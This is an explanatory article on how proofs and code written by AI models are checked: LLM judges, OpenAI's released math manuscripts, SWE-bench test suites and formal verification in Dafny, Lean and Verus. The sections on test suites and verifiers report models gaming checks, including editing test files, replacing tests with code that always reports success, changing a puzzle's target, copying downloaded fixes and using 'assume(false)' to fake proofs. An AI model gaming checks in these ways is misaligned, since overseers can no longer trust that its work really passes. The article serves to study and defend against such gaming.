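In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, 15 models solved problems and judged one another's solutions. Nearly all the judges rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the model that produced them was stronger. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a newer and stronger model.

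Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of errors the models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong models are more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake, so the solution looks well organized. An analysis by a separate model found fewer surface errors in the work of stronger models, which supports this explanation.

Suppose that each model is right half the time and that the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions. With this drop, about 75% of the solutions it accepts from the weaker model would be correct, but only 53% of those from the stronger one, because the judge would catch few of the stronger model's errors. In reality a stronger model is right more often, which offsets some of the loss, but checking still helps it less. On one group of problems, the gap in accuracy between a smaller and a larger Gemma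 2 model fell from 10.3 points to 2.5 when GPT-4o filtered the solutions of both.

Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so they did not measure how well judges detect invalid proofs. The 0.17 figure also comes from an older judge checking a stronger model, and a judge that improves along with the models it checks might do better. Still, their explanation should apply to proofs, where a typical fatal error is a missed case in a tidy argument.

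### Repeated grading and correlated errors

Grading a proof several times can catch more errors. Kong and colleagues' final verifier reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight passes accept it. They call this pessimistic verification. In their test of 94 proofs, a single pass accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones. With eight passes, the verifier accepted 79.4% of valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of invalid ones.

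If the eight passes had been independent, a valid proof would have had about a 19% chance (0.814⁸) of surviving all of them, and an invalid one less than a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.23⁸). The actual figures show that the passes mostly repeated the same verdict on the same proof. This kept the verifier from rejecting most valid proofs, but it also limited how many additional errors it found.

The verifier still balanced the two rates better overall than GPT-5.5, which accepted 63.2% of the valid proofs in this test and rejected 80.0% of the invalid ones. Kong and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. When trained without the repaired proofs, it rejected too many proofs and accepted only 56.8% of the valid ones. The test proofs were new to the verifier, but it was trained on other proofs of the benchmark's problems, so it may do less well on unfamiliar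 problems.

Using different models might seem to solve the problem of repeated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The standard was the majority opinion of 100 people. If k judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of φ, then

effective number of independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

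For these nine judges, the correlation φ was 0.391, which makes their votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation where equally accurate judges voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine actual judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

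Kohli's exact figure may not carry over to proofs, because judging a proof is very different from deciding whether one sentence follows from another. People also disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. But a panel of judges still has to be tested for shared errors before anyone treats its agreement as strong evidence.

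### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A large test of how well proofs in ordinary language can be checked began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 research mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the results.

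About 42% of the manuscripts' main results came with a formal proof in Lean, according to repository figures cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. A company representative put the share released without full verification at about 50%, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, so readers had to rely on the written argument for those results.

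The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Such errors are often recoverable, but Retraction Watch reports that this one invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. The error spread because later papers depended on the result. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements, among other changes. Fakti.bg credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the problem, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

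Within about a day, people had found reasons to withdraw or revise 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the total. That percentage is not an estimate of how many manuscripts contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Finding mistakes in a proof takes specialists, and few exist for any given topic. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. That would have let mathematicians begin with the results least likely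 to be wrong.

Asking an LLM judge is quicker, but its answer can be hard to interpret. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and getting the answer that at least one of the high-profile results was "a serious hallucination". That answer may be a reason to examine the proof, but alone it is weak evidence of an error. Kong and colleagues found that even a leading judge can reject many valid proofs, and the research-level arguments in the release were harder than those in their test.

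### What referees assess besides correctness

A journal referee also asks whether a result is new and important, whether the paper credits earlier work, and whether readers can learn from it. A correct proof can fail to meet any of these standards. In August 2026, OpenAI published a smaller set of results, *OpenAI's Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which the model formalized every argument in Lean. Experts who studied the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent literature without properly citing them. Formal checking could not have revealed this, because citations don't affect whether a proof is valid.

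A formal proof does not guarantee that the paper published with it is correct. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. In that case the theorem is secure, but the paper explains why it is true with an argument that the computer did not check.

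The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, says that proofs provide both certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true. Some of the October manuscripts did poorly at providing that understanding. A senior colleague of the mathematician in Information Age tried to read a paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The quality varied, however. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors better, according to Infobae.

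Petrov and colleagues tried to measure aspects of proof quality separately from correctness. They used 382 competition problems and compared two models' proofs of the same problem only when both were correct. They measured how concise a proof is, how little calculation it needs, how easy its ideas are to follow, how varied a model's proofs are, and how well the model can use a requested technique. For conciseness, they asked a strong model to shorten each proof as far as possible without changing its logic. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions.

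Most of the measures correlated only weakly with accuracy, so the most accurate model's proofs are not necessarily easy to read. Prompting could improve a particular quality, but it often moderately reduced correctness. The measures are limited because language models made most of the comparisons, and because experts and students may want different things from a proof. None of the five directly measures insight, which is harder to define than length.

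An open letter by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, also focused on understanding. In September 2026, the medallists warned that AI companies' race to solve famous problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics, as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that a solution is valuable mainly as a sign of understanding. People who solved such problems themselves usually had to develop new ideas that others could use. A model can now produce the solution without anyone learning those ideas.

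Understanding can come after a result has been checked. The Jacobian counterexample fits on three lines, and anyone can check it with simple algebra. Terence Tao explained the structure behind it after it was already known to work. But a long manuscript that specialists cannot follow gives them much less to work with, even if every step is correct.

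## Running programs against tests

Anyone can check a program by running it and looking at what it does, without reading its code. Most software projects already have a suite of tests, and developers now use such suites to reward code-writing models. A suite can accept a program that fails on untested inputs. It can also reject a correct program that differs from the one the tests' author had in mind.

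### From program to verdict

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, applies this procedure to real software. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The model receives the report or request, called an issue, along with the code as it was before the fix. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A grading program applies the patch in a container, an isolated environment with fixed versions of Python and its libraries, and checks whether the tests pass.

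OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests that a model's patch must pass, neither of which the model can see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second set passes both before and after a correct fix, and is there to catch patches that break something else.

A pass shows that the program behaved as the tests required on those inputs and in that environment. A different version of Python, or Windows instead of Linux, can change the result. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that runs tests during training and, before grading, compares the memory limit, time zone and other settings with their declared values. Some tests also pass or fail at random, regardless of what the patch does.

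The inputs matter even more. This function is supposed to return the median of a list of numbers:

```python
def median(values):
    return sorted(values)[len(values) // 2]
```

Suppose a function meant to find the median of a list sorts the list and returns the value in the middle. It passes a suite of three tests: [7] should give 7, [3, 1, 2] should give 2, and [5, 1, 4, 2, 3] should give 3. But for [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, when the median is 2.5, halfway between the two middle values. The tests miss this easy mistake because they all use lists of odd length.

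### Strengthening a suite

A short program can generate thousands of random lists, about half of them with even length, but each list needs a correct answer to check the output against. In differential testing, those answers come from a trusted implementation of the same task, such as the median function in Python's standard library. If the two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and it isn't always the new one. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a 2021 set of short Python tasks, had errors.

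That finding came from EvalPlus, a 2023 project that gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests. With the larger suites, models' pass@k scores fell by as much as 28.9%. (Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes.)

Property-based testing doesn't require the tester to know the right answer for each input. The tester states a rule that every correct program obeys, and the software searches for an input that breaks it. For example, changing the sign of every number in a list should change the sign of the median. The function above returns 3 for 1, 2, 3, 4 but −2 for −1, −2, −3, −4, so this rule exposes the mistake. Some true rules don't expose it. At least half of the values in a list are no larger than the median, and at least half are no smaller, but the wrong answer 3 also satisfies that rule. The sign rule misses other mistakes, since a function that always returns 0 obeys it.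 Testers therefore combine several rules.

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects errors. It starts from a correct program, makes small deliberate changes, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and counts how many of these "mutants" the suite catches. For example, a correct median function has a line that averages the two middle values of an even-length list. The three tests above never run that line, so they catch no mutant that changes only that line. An uncaught mutant doesn't always indicate a gap in the suite, because some changes have no effect on the program's behavior and no test can catch them.

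A simpler measure, coverage, is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. It would also reveal the missing line here, but tests can run a line without checking that it is correct. Adding the list [2, 2] to the tests would give full coverage of the correct function, but the mistaken function would still pass because both middle values are 2.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used coverage and mutants to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI had selected in 2024 with the help of software engineers. A language model first wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote wrong patches that passed the original tests, and new tests to catch them. The 30 leading systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger suites rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%). The top system's score fell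 from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

The model's first new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 190 tasks. Working on coverage raised the number of tasks only to 198, and adding mutants then raised it to 251.

In one of these tasks, Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The password has to be text, so the reference patch converts it to text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, even though they fail when the password is a number.

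### How many passing patches are wrong

Estimates of how many passing patches are wrong vary widely, partly because auditors look for errors in different ways. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with their fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the projects' own tests and found that 7.2% to 8.4% of the passing patches from three tools failed. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an automated auditor that wrote new tests for each passing patch, looking for any difference in behavior from the reference patch. The auditor rejected 26.8% of the passing patches.

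A patch can differ from the reference patch and still be correct, for example by wording an error message differently. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 1,344 passing patches by leading models on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark. Of these, 542 (40%) produced a different result from the reference patch on a requirement in the instructions. Two language models both classified 47 patches as wrong, and a stricter review by a model confirmed only 12, or 0.9% of the 1,344.

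*TestJack* (2026) presents another audit, which writes tests from the task's instructions and uses only those that the reference patch passes. According to Rajan, this audit rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and used different rules for confirming an error. Rajan calls the 0.9% a lower bound, and no person labeled those cases, so the actual share is quite uncertain.

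Those figures describe patches from models that were trying to solve the task. Rajan also asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without fixing the issue. It succeeded on 11 tasks (22.4%). The first version of the study reported 14 successes (28.6%), and Gupta and Joshi's survey gives nearly the same percentage, but three of those 14 patches turned out to be correct fixes.

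With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share rose to 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the test suite. The attackers also saw part of the reference patch, labeled as the fix they had to avoid. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. The rates also count differences on inputs not mentioned in the issue, and excluding those lowers the 57.8% to 21.8%. The 49 tasks came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

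Careful repair does not remove the problem. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of that benchmark's 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 still wrote incorrect patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 tasks that Rajan sampled from the new version. Some of these patches handled only the exact inputs in the tests.

Language models can write the missing tests, but many of those tests are defective. When Sonnet 4 wrote tests to block known wrong patches, 65 of 105 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Some imported code from the wrong place, and at least one expected the opposite of the documented behavior. A language model that judged one round of repairs reported success on seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed success on only one. Rajan also cites *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which found that only 9.21% of model-written suites both accepted correct patches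 and rejected incorrect ones.

Running each new test on both the reference patch and the wrong patch catches most of these defects. The test should pass on the first and fail on the second. With this check, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in a public training set.

### Suites that reject correct programs

Developers usually write tests to confirm that their own fix works, so the tests may depend on choices that another programmer would make differently. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the original fix added a function called "get_annotation". The test file imports this function, but its name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails before the tests start. In another task, the tests check fixes for three separate issues, although the model receives the description of only one.

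OpenAI found such flaws when it audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks, most often tests that required a particular implementation (35.5%) or functionality that the description did not mention (18.8%). Models often failed these tasks, so the percentage would be lower for the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be defective.

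Models can do better on tests like these by remembering the original fixes, which they may have seen in training because the projects are public. In one task, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only". While working on it, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added that parameter around version 4.1. A model without that memory could write an equally good fix but fail because it gave the parameter a different name.

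OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too. Some of the benchmark's tests are too strict, and others check so little that incomplete fixes pass.

One way to confirm that a test is too strict is to relax it and grade old patches again. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) did this on tasks that language models had flagged, loosening only the suspicious requirement. Well over half of the regraded patches then passed. This shows that the requirement had caused them to fail, though it doesn't prove that they were correct.

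Strengthening a test suite can add new tests that reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that, for 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests depended on details of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before reporting their main results. They call the 10.6% a false-negative rate, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that it is the share of tasks with faulty tests. The share of correct patches that those tests would reject could be higher or lower.

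### Test results and maintainers' decisions

A project's maintainers consider more than test results when they decide whether to merge a patch into the official code. The evaluation organization METR compared test results with maintainers' judgments in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

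The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline to adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were for style or project conventions, but others were for patches that broke other code or did not solve the issue.

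The models could not revise their patches in response to comments, which human developers normally do. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers also checked a few patches that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues. OpenAI's much higher figure came from tasks it had chosen because a model kept failing them.

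Maintainers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster and that maintainers merged. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the program slower. Twenty-eight of the fixes came with tests, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the fix had done anything.

### Training on a leaky suite

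Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether weak tests damage a model in training, which is a separate question from how many wrong programs they accept. Zhang trained two copies of a small Qwen model on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy earned rewards by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a different suite from EvalPlus, with about 105 per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and fixed the main analysis in advance.

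The copy with the weaker tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On new tasks, which Zhang graded with the larger suites, the copy with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74, so there may be a small difference in either direction, but a large one is unlikely. Both copies improved over the original model.

The model earned a lot of undeserved reward, but this did little harm because the training method compares eight programs for the same task. If a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training does not favor the wrong one. Wrong programs received all of the positive reinforcement only when every passing program in a group was wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass.

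The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the share of reward that went to them did not grow. Zhang also found no growth in longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models, although the check on one of them could have missed a modest increase. These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might pass the tests in ways that these never did.

The stronger tests also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger suites, and judged 47.57% to be wrong. The rest included correct programs that faulty tests had rejected and programs that had failed on inputs the task did not allow.

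Zhang predicted which tasks would have problems with a check that took little compute. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model and looked for any that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. On tasks with such programs, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Developers could therefore use this check to find the worst suites and repair them first.

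Weak tests can also let wrong programs into fine-tuning data. Rajan checked 873 solutions from a public training set in which every solution had passed its tests. A language model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, and two further reviews gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%.

### Models that can change their own tests

The consequences are more serious when a model can edit the tests. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using puzzles in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test, and its reward depended on whether the test passed. The researchers separately checked each answer against the original puzzle but did not use the result in training.

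Of eight models, two learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Before training the other six with reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. The team had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. During reinforcement learning, two Qwen models cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at the peak and solved fewer puzzles honestly. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, hardly cheated. Gupta and Joshi note that selecting examples by whether they are actually correct, instead of whether they pass the test, removes the cheating that models learn from them.

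The type of cheating also depended on the training. A model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Another model, which had first seen examples from o4-mini, replaced the test with code that always reported success. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzles with a model trained on examples, 10% of which showed cheating. That model also abandoned the arithmetic and edited the test file.

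Models can learn to cheat even after their early attempts fail. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small models on programming problems in a setting where they could interfere with the tests. Their attempts to cheat failed in the first ten training steps, and they turned to solving the problems honestly. But the problems were too hard for this to earn them much reward, and from about step 25 they found a way to cheat that worked. According to Gupta and Joshi, one of the models ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems.

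The main remedy is to grade the work in an environment the model has never touched. The service in *Sandman* takes only the patch, restores the official tests and runs them in a separate container. It leaves out test configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on setting up software, goes further by destroying the model's environment, copying selected files into a new one and rebuilding everything from them. A server that the model started by hand earns no credit, because it disappears with the old environment.

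Test cases may also need to be isolated from one another. One task asks for a program that works in both Python and C. In the original grading setup, the Python part could replace the compiled C program before the C program was run. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) prevents this by running each case in a fresh copy of the environment.

A model with internet access can look up the answer instead of changing the tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which covers the training of the model of that name, describes agents that downloaded a newer version of the software they were supposed to repair and copied the fix. The developers responded by restricting network access.

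Such measures can work well. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which securing the graders reduced the cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of honest success. The separation may still be incomplete. The containers in *Sandman* share the core of the host's operating system, which an attacker might exploit. Isolation also can't stop a submitted program from recognizing the inputs in a limited test suite and giving the right answers only for those. Rejecting such a program requires better tests or a proof that covers every input.

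## Proving that a program meets its specification

A proof can cover every input because it is based on the program's text rather than on test runs. Computer scientists developed the basic method, deductive program verification, in the 1960s, but for decades it took too much work for most projects. The team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). Language models can now write many such proofs in minutes. They are less reliable at writing the specification, and if the specification is wrong, a proof that the program meets it doesn't show that the program does what was intended.

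### From an annotated program to logical formulas

A specification usually has a precondition, which says what inputs a program must handle, and a postcondition, which says what must be true of the output. For a program C with precondition P and postcondition Q, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, express the claim as a formula:

for all x and y, if P(x) and y = C(x), then Q(x, y)

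The formula makes no promise about inputs that violate the precondition.

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers write these conditions next to the code. This program adds up the first n odd numbers:

```
method SumOdd(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures s == n * n
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == i * i
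  {
    s := s + 2 * i + 1;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The precondition follows `requires`, and the postcondition follows `ensures`. The loop is the hard part, because it can run any number of times and the verifier can't check every possible run. The programmer therefore adds a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and after each pass. Here the invariant is that i lies between 0 and n and that s equals i².

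Dafny translates the annotated program into formulas called verification conditions. For this loop, the main ones are:

- At the start: if n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n and 0 = 0².
- After each pass: if 0 ≤ i < n and s = i², then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n and s + 2i + 1 = (i + 1)².
- At the end: if 0 ≤ i ≤ n, s = i² and i is not less than n, then s = n².

This is the same induction as in the Lean proof of the theorem. Dafny also checks that the loop ends. It must end because n − i gets smaller with every pass and cannot fall below zero.

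An SMT solver, an automated reasoning program, then looks for values that would make one of the formulas false. If it proves there are none, the program passes. A rejection may mean only that the proof needs more work, because the solver can run out of time on a correct program or the invariant can be too weak. Without the line `invariant s == i * i`, the third formula would contain no information about s, and Dafny would reject the program even though the code is right. Verus works similarly for Rust. It reports which condition failed but gives no input that breaks it, as Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) note in *TLA-Verus*.

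In Lean, a programmer can write a function and prove a theorem about it directly. For programs with loops, a Lean library called Velvet generates verification conditions much as Dafny does. Users have to trust Dafny's translation of a program into these conditions, whereas a theorem checked by Lean guarantees that a program is correct if the conditions Velvet generates hold, according to *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026). A solver handles the easy conditions, and a person or an AI can write Lean proofs for the rest. *WybeCoder* (2026) used this combination on VERINA, a set of 189 small programming tasks, and raised the success rate from 15% to 55% with limited computing power.

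### Specifications that allow too much

Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring only that the output be sorted:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

This program always returns an empty list, and it passes, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input would rule it out but would still allow a list of zeros. Requiring the same values as well would allow [1, 1, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 3]. What the programmer needs is that each value appears equally often in the input and the output:

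```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

For whole numbers, the two `ensures` lines together allow exactly one output for each input. Sorting emails by date can have several acceptable outputs, because two emails can have the same date. If the user wants those emails to stay in their original order, the specification has to require that too.

A precondition can also make the task too easy. If the precondition for a sorting task requires the input to be sorted already, a program that returns its input unchanged will pass. Nair and colleagues demonstrated this kind of flaw with a specification whose precondition excluded all the inputs the program was supposed to handle. A score based only on outputs would still have been perfect, because the postcondition accepted every correct example output and rejected every wrong one.

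Developers can test a specification by trying to verify wrong programs against it. *SWE-Proof* does this for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The code from before the fix and most mutants of the corrected code must fail to verify. One task is to compute a box around the points of a plot. Its specification requires every point to lie inside the box and, to rule out oversized boxes, each side of the box to touch a point.

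Another approach is to use a simple program as the specification for a fast one. In his March 2026 talk *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes writing a three-line function that applies an operation to every element of a tree. He asked an AI for a more efficient version and a proof that the two always give the same result, and it wrote 70 lines of code and proof. This works well when the simple program is easy to get right, because the fast version will reproduce any mistake in it and the proof will still hold.

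### What a pass covers

A program that passes verification meets its specification on every input the precondition allows. ImperialViolet, an engineer's blog, gives an example from a decoder for Zstandard, a popular compression format. The format's official description has three sample outputs for the step that builds a table of states. The engineer used these as tests and also had language models prove four properties of the table for all inputs. Two of these properties are that the table has the right size and that, for every symbol in use and every target state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to the target. Several models could write these proofs in about 20 minutes, though they had to change the code to make it easier to reason about.

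The theorem applies only when the function returns a table. A function that always reported failure would therefore satisfy the theorem, but it would fail all three tests, which require the function to return a table.

Every proof depends on a model of the programming language and the machine. Dafny's `int` type has no largest value, while a 64-bit integer in C does. A verifier for C has to show that calculations stay in range and that pointers refer to valid memory. Users must still trust the compiler, the hardware and any outside code that the proof makes assumptions about.

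Most specifications leave out speed and memory use. The Zstandard decoder is ten times slower than the standard tool, and none of its theorems rules that out. Timing can also be a security problem. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) imagines a cryptographic library that always computes the right result but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. An attacker could measure the difference and learn about the key. A proof can rule out such a leak only if the specification covers timing.

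### The case of lean-zip

In February 2026, Kim Morrison of the nonprofit that develops Lean had Anthropic's Claude convert zlib to Lean. Zlib is a C compression library used by a huge number of programs. According to de Moura, Claude first wrote a readable Lean version that passed zlib's existing tests, then stated and proved theorems about the code. Work also began on a faster version with a proof that it matches the first. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (chihchengliang, 2026) reports that the project, called lean-zip, had taken about 660 sessions with Claude by late April. The proof is 32,000 lines long, according to AI Engineer (2026).

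In simplified notation, this is the main theorem:

if data is smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, then decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The AI proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level, for any input smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes). In his March talk, de Moura said that the AI had proved the code correct "for every possible input", which overlooks the size limit. He explains elsewhere that the limit came from how the AI built the proof and that a human engineer would probably have avoided it. By June, according to a presentation on Lean's website (2026), the caller set a maximum output size and the theorem covered any input up to that size.

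The round-trip theorem alone does not show that lean-zip is a working replacement for zlib. A compressor and decompressor that return their input unchanged would satisfy it, and so would a pair that uses a format no other program can read. The project also proved theorems about individual parts of the library, such as its checksums. But the evidence that lean-zip works with other programs' files comes largely from the tests, which cover only a limited number of files.

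The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes a search for flaws in the lean-zip library. The blogger had an AI agent, another instance of Claude, search a copy of the library with the theorems and documentation removed, so that it would not give up once it learned that the code was verified. The agent used fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours. The search found two flaws, both outside the proved code.

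The first was in the part that reads ZIP archives. An archive records the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking it against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had written a theorem about this part of the library, so it had no specification to violate.

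The second flaw was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for all Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime needs n + 24 bytes, but 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime would reserve 23 bytes and then allow a program to read far more data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A proof about a Lean program assumes the runtime is correct, so no theorem about lean-zip could have exposed this flaw. Lean's developers fixed it on 14 April 2026, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

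The blogger considers it remarkable that the search found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is good evidence for Lean but weak evidence about the proofs, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in code without theorems. The unproved archive reader had none of its own either. Fuzzers also mainly detect crashes, so they could miss a program that returns the wrong data without crashing. The proof rules out such errors for the round trip of compression and decompression.

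A similar pattern had already appeared in CompCert, a verified compiler for C. The blogger cites a 2011 study that found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization stages but some in its unverified front end.

### Proofs made empty by assumptions

Program verifiers let users declare some facts without proof, because no proof about a program can establish how the hardware or an outside library behaves. In Verus, the line `assume(P)` adds P to the known facts. With `assume(false)`, a proof can establish any claim, because anything follows from a false statement, and Verus will still report zero errors. An AI agent whose only goal is to pass the verifier can use this to avoid writing a real proof.

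TLA-Verus, a project by Strelbytska and colleagues, tests whether AI agents can prove properties of system designs. It starts with designs in TLA+, a language that engineers at companies such as Amazon use, and translates them into Verus. An agent then tries to prove one property of each design. A proof counts only if it passes Verus and two other automatic checks.

One check compares the finished file with the original task. The agent may add new definitions and lemmas, but the code, the specification and the theorem statement must stay the same. This prevents the agent from replacing the task with an easier one.

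The other check rejects any use of `assume` or a similar feature that was not in the original task. Both `admit` and `axiom` make Verus accept a claim without proof, and `external_body` makes it accept a function's postcondition without checking the function's body. The check also catches disguised uses, such as importing `admit` under another name or hiding `assume(false)` inside a macro. The agents and the checking software run under separate user accounts, so an agent can't approve its own work.

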